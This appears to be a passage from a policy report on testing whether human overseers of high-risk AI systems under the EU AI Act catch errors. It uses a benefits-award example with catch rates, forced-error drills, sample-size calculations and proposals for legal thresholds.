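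Checking oversight against a list is quick and cheap, and it can show that something essential is missing, but not that the listed measures work. For example, an official who has taken a course on automation bias may still approve every proposal without reading it.

More detailed questions help up to a point. Punzi and colleagues ask employers when it would be right to override their hiring software, and how the software alerts overseers to those situations. An employer that cannot answer has found a gap in its oversight. But Langer and colleagues note that nobody can write an exhaustive checklist. The EDPS presents its own checklist for EU institutions as an aid to reflection and finding gaps, so ticking every box does not prove that oversight is good.

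Much of the available advice on compliance goes no further than procedures and documents. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements to ways of verifying them, which it divides into "controls" (procedures and documents) and "tests" (measurements of how a system behaves). All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls, while five of its seven for technical robustness are tests. There is no obvious reason to accept a document as proof that a tired official notices mistakes, when engineers would hardly accept one as proof that software can handle a heavy load.

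In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count the errors they detect and correct. An experiment can also compare two designs, for instance by giving half the overseers a new screen. Experiments produce direct evidence, but only about the people, system and errors tested. A result from a benefits office may not hold in a hospital, and a software update or a change of staff can make it out of date. Langer and colleagues also warn that experiments take money and expertise, which small organisations may not have.

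They suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. For high-risk systems, it seems wiser to run at least a small experiment even when the checklist results look clear, since the employers in the ICO's report could have ticked many of its boxes. The checklist should still come first, because there is no point in testing officials who have no power to change an award.

A provider can run an experiment with typical users before it sells the system, but the deployer needs to test its own staff under its own workload. A regulator that doubts the results could ask for every answer rather than a summary, or choose the test cases itself so that nobody can pick easy ones.

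### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong outputs that overseers correct ÷ all wrong outputs |
| Wrong-change rate | Right outputs that overseers make wrong ÷ all right outputs |
| Time to intervene | From the start of the fault to the overseer's action |
| Time to reach a safe state | From the overseer's action to the safe state |
| Error rate without the overseer | Wrong outputs ÷ all outputs |
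| Error rate with the overseer | Wrong final decisions ÷ all decisions |

To use these measures, the authority needs to know the right award in each test case. It could ask two experienced officials to assess every file independently, without seeing the software's proposal. If one arrives at €850 and the other at €950, the authority could count any award in between as right.

It should also record errors that officials notice but do not fully correct. An official who sees that €400 is too low and awards €600 instead of €900 has noticed the problem, but the family still gets too little. The remedy may be to give officials better information about incomes rather than to tell them to pay more attention.

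Response times can mislead if they leave out people who never acted. Suppose that in a drill with ten overseers, seven halt the system within four minutes and three notice nothing. The average for those seven would look excellent, so the report should also state that three failed to intervene.

### When overseers add errors

Suppose the aid software proposes awards in 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Officials catch 60% of the errors, which removes 30 and leaves 20. They also wrongly change 4% of the 950 correct proposals, which adds 38. The authority ends up with 58 wrong awards, eight more than if it had accepted every proposal.

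The catch rate alone would not have revealed this, because officials who changed every proposal they saw would catch all 50 errors but also make most of the other awards wrong.

The two rates depend partly on how sure officials want to be before they step in. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as *signal detection*, in which an overseer collects clues until they justify an intervention. The standard mathematical model of signal detection assumes that the strength of the clues follows a bell curve. It can estimate what would happen if the same officials, no better or worse at judging files, became more cautious or more suspicious:

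| Officials override when they are | Errors caught | Right awards spoiled | Wrong awards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 40% | 1.2% | 41 |
| Fairly sure | 60% | 4% | 58 |
| Mildly suspicious | 80% | 12.25% | 126 |

A manager who responds to missed errors by telling everyone to be more suspicious could therefore make the awards much worse. Better information would help more, because it can raise the catch rate without raising the false alarm rate.

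If some errors do far more harm than others, a test of oversight should measure the harm as well as count the errors. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. If each of the software's errors costs a family €500 and each error by an official costs €50, the software's 50 errors cause €25,000 of losses when it works alone. With the officials, 20 of those errors remain and 38 new ones are added, so the losses are 20 × €500 + 38 × €50 = €11,900. The number of errors rises from 50 to 58, but the losses fall by more than half. An authority should report both the number of errors and the harm, and explain how it weighed the errors.

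### Spain's forced-error test

AESIA recommends that high-risk systems have a *forced error* mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people rely on the system too much. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it with realistic data and cases, first before the system goes live and later to train overseers. In AESIA's medical example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. To pass, the doctor has to recognise the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

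The mode must work only in test environments, because a deliberate mistake in live use could lead to a wrong decision about a real person. This protects patients and families, but it also limits what the test can show, because people behave differently when they expect a test. An official who knows that today's files contain deliberate mistakes will read them more carefully than on an ordinary day with 50 families waiting.

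A short test may also end before people's attention fades. The testers of Anthropic's coding agent let more dangerous commands through as a session went on, so a test that covered only the start would have made them look much better than they were.

The authority can make the test more realistic by running it for a full shift, at the normal pace, with as few errors as the software usually makes. Some sessions should contain no deliberate errors, so that officials can't assume there is always one to find. The errors should resemble past mistakes, such as an outdated income or a child missing from the record. An obvious error, such as an award of €40,000 a month, would be too easy to notice.

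*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software that AI systems build and test, goes further and recommends exposing reviewers to planted faults over time so that they keep practising their checks. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. The aid authority could put invented families in the live queue and block all payments to them. Officials would know that tests happen, but not when.

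This would give a better picture of everyday work, but AESIA's objection still applies. If the block failed, the authority would pay a family that does not exist, and every invented file takes time from a real one. Deliberately introducing errors into an insulin pump in live use would be indefensible. A benefits office might reasonably use a few invented files if it told its staff about the practice and tested the block first.

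### How many errors a test needs

Officials who catch nine out of ten planted errors have not shown that they catch 90% in general, because they may have been lucky. Suppose the authority wants to show, with 95% confidence, that their catch rate is above 90%. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching 29 errors out of 29 would be:

*0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047*

This is below 5%, so a perfect score on 29 errors is enough. A perfect score on 28 is not, because 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052. If the authority wants to allow for misses, it needs a longer test:

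| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

The authority has to choose the number of errors in the test beforehand. If it plans for 29, sees the officials miss one and then extends the test to 46, it gives them a second chance to pass by luck.

Good teams will also often fail a short test. Officials who catch 95% of errors in the long run would catch all 29 planted errors only about 23% of the time. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a team catches less than 90%. With 200 planted errors, the authority could allow 12 misses, and the same officials would pass about four times in five.

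The longer test takes a lot of time. If one file in 20 contains an error, a test with 29 errors requires 580 files, or 58 hours of work at 6 minutes per file. A test with 200 errors would take the officials 400 hours. The authority might therefore accept a less certain result, as long as it states the uncertainty.

The calculation also assumes that the errors in the test are representative of those that occur in practice. If all 29 are outdated incomes, the test shows only whether officials notice outdated incomes. And if ten officials share the 29 errors, each sees about three, so the result is some evidence about the team but very little about any one official.

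### Monitoring oversight in daily use

Once the system is live, the authority can track how often officials override it. A low override rate alone does not show that oversight works, because officials may have stopped reading the system's output. To interpret the rate, the authority also needs to know how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the override rate with the measured error rate, and treats an operator who never overrides a system known to make errors as not reviewing it.

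A high rate can also mislead, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reviewing individual cases as well as the numbers. The authority can estimate the catch rate on real cases by having experienced officials reassess a random sample of files without seeing the proposal or the award.

Suppose officials handle 4,000 proposals in a month and override 40 of them. The authority checks all 40 overrides and finds that 30 corrected an error and 10 replaced a correct award with a wrong one. It then reassesses 200 of the 3,960 accepted proposals and finds that 6, or 3%, are wrong, which suggests that about 119 of the 3,960 are wrong. The officials therefore caught 30 of about 149 errors, or about 20%.

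With only 6 errors in the sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. Even a 41% catch rate should worry the authority, which would not have found the problem from an override rate of 1%.

Other records can show where to look:

- **Review times.** The authority should compare them with the time a careful review takes and watch for drops late in a shift or when the queue is long. It should not reward long reviews, or officials will leave files open while they make coffee.
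- **Disagreements.** If officials sometimes record their own award before they see the proposal, the authority can count how often they differ and how often they then give way. Officials who disagree with 12% of proposals but override only 1% are abandoning most of their own judgements, and a sample would show whether they are right to.
- **Appeals.** A small number of appeals may mean that families are satisfied, or that they don't know how to appeal or are afraid to. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore also looks at how easy the procedure is to use, how often appeals succeed and whether the same problem returns.
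- **Drills.** Each drill gives a new figure for the time to intervene and the time to reach a safe state. The authority should compare these figures with earlier drills and with the time to harm.

The legal blog Data Protection Report (2019) described ICO guidance that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Data protection law may treat these reviewers' decisions as solely automated.

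The draft oversight standard will probably cover some of this. The table of contents from DIN includes clauses headed "Testing for automation bias", "Overload and conflict" and "Review of oversight assignments".

### When to redesign or withdraw

The authority should decide what counts as a bad result before it sees any results. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can afterwards defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one. In its audit guidance, the ICO asks for a written test plan that states the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and for a report to senior management.

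The authority's next step depends on the failure. If officials mainly miss outdated incomes, the provider can show the date of each figure more clearly or correct the software. If one official made 25 of the 38 wrong changes, the authority should reassess that person's cases and provide training before it redesigns anything. If officials in general add more errors than they remove, the authority could require evidence for each override or give officials information that the software lacks. Once Article 14 applies, the authority may not simply remove the overseers from a high-risk system.

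Sometimes the aid authority should restrict the software while it looks for a remedy. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a committee limits an AI tool for brain scans to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends its use for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. The aid authority could likewise stop using the software for families with irregular incomes and have officials assess them by hand. The ICO also suggests switching to a manual process and agreeing on how long developers have to fix the fault.

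If a system has failed its tests, the authority should find out how well officials do without it before deciding to keep it. Suppose officials working alone make 45 errors in 1,000 cases, the software alone makes 50, and officials using the software make 58. The families would then be better off without the software, unless it saves enough time to help them in some other way. The case for withdrawing the system is strongest if a redesigned version also fails, or if a fault can do irreversible harm before anyone can bring the system to a safe state.

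Organisations should test their oversight again even after it passes. Langer and colleagues leave open how often they should do so. A new software version, a different group of applicants or a large change of staff would each be a good reason to repeat the test.

### The missing legal threshold

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no minimum catch rate, maximum error rate or time limit. A provider whose overseers catch 60% of errors cannot tell from the article whether that is enough.

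Langer and colleagues point out that, without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant. But a careful small company may avoid AI because it can't tell what a regulator will accept.

A number would be difficult to choose because, as Baum and Laux note, there is no ground truth for "safe enough", and the effect of oversight depends on the technology, the people and the setting. Choosing one for fairness is even harder, because fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Two regulators could examine the same awards and disagree about which ones the official should have changed.

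Requiring the same catch rate for every system could also favour the more harmful arrangement. If the minimum were 50%, overseers who caught 60% of 50 errors would pass and leave 20 errors, while overseers who caught none of 5 errors would fail and leave only 5. The requirement would also give organisations a reason to plant errors that are easy to find.

A better minimum standard would require the overseer to reduce the expected harm compared with the system alone. Even so, the officials who turned 50 errors into 58 would fail it unless the errors they removed were worse than those they added. Meeting this standard is not sufficient, however, because an overseer could slightly improve a terrible system and still leave it terrible.

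The law therefore also needs a limit on the harm that remains. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) describes a draft European standard with methods for judging whether risk management measures reduce risk to an acceptable level. The draft oversight standard includes the heading "Limitations on residual risk". Such standards could give providers a common method, but somebody still has to decide how many families may receive a wrong award.

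Langer and colleagues want a middle ground between checklists and experiments, with standards that follow new research. One practical version would leave the limits to each field but prescribe the procedure. A provider or deployer would set its limits in advance, test overseers on right and wrong outputs, and give the regulator all the results, including failed tests. The regulator would need the power to reject limits that are too generous, since organisations have an obvious reason to set lenient limits for themselves.
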